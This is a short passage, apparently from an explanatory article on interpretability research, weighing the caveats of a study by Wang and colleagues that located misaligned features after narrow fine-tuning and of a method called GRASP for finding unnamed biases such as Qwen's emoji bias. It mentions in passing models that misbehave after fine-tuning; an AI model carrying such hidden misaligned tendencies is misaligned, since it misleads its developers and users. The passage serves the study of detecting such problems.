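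Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, and a judge could recognize it easily. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so they expected the misaligned features to be among the largest changes in the model.

These caveats apply to GRASP as well. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues knew which bias to measure in each experiment, chose datasets that plausibly met their assumptions, and trained for at most three passes over a few thousand examples. Turning a pretrained model into an assistant changes its tone, skills and refusals all at once. In that setting, a bias nobody has named may account for only a few of more than a thousand directions, as Qwen's bias toward emoji did, and the strongest direction may reflect something the developer meant to teach.
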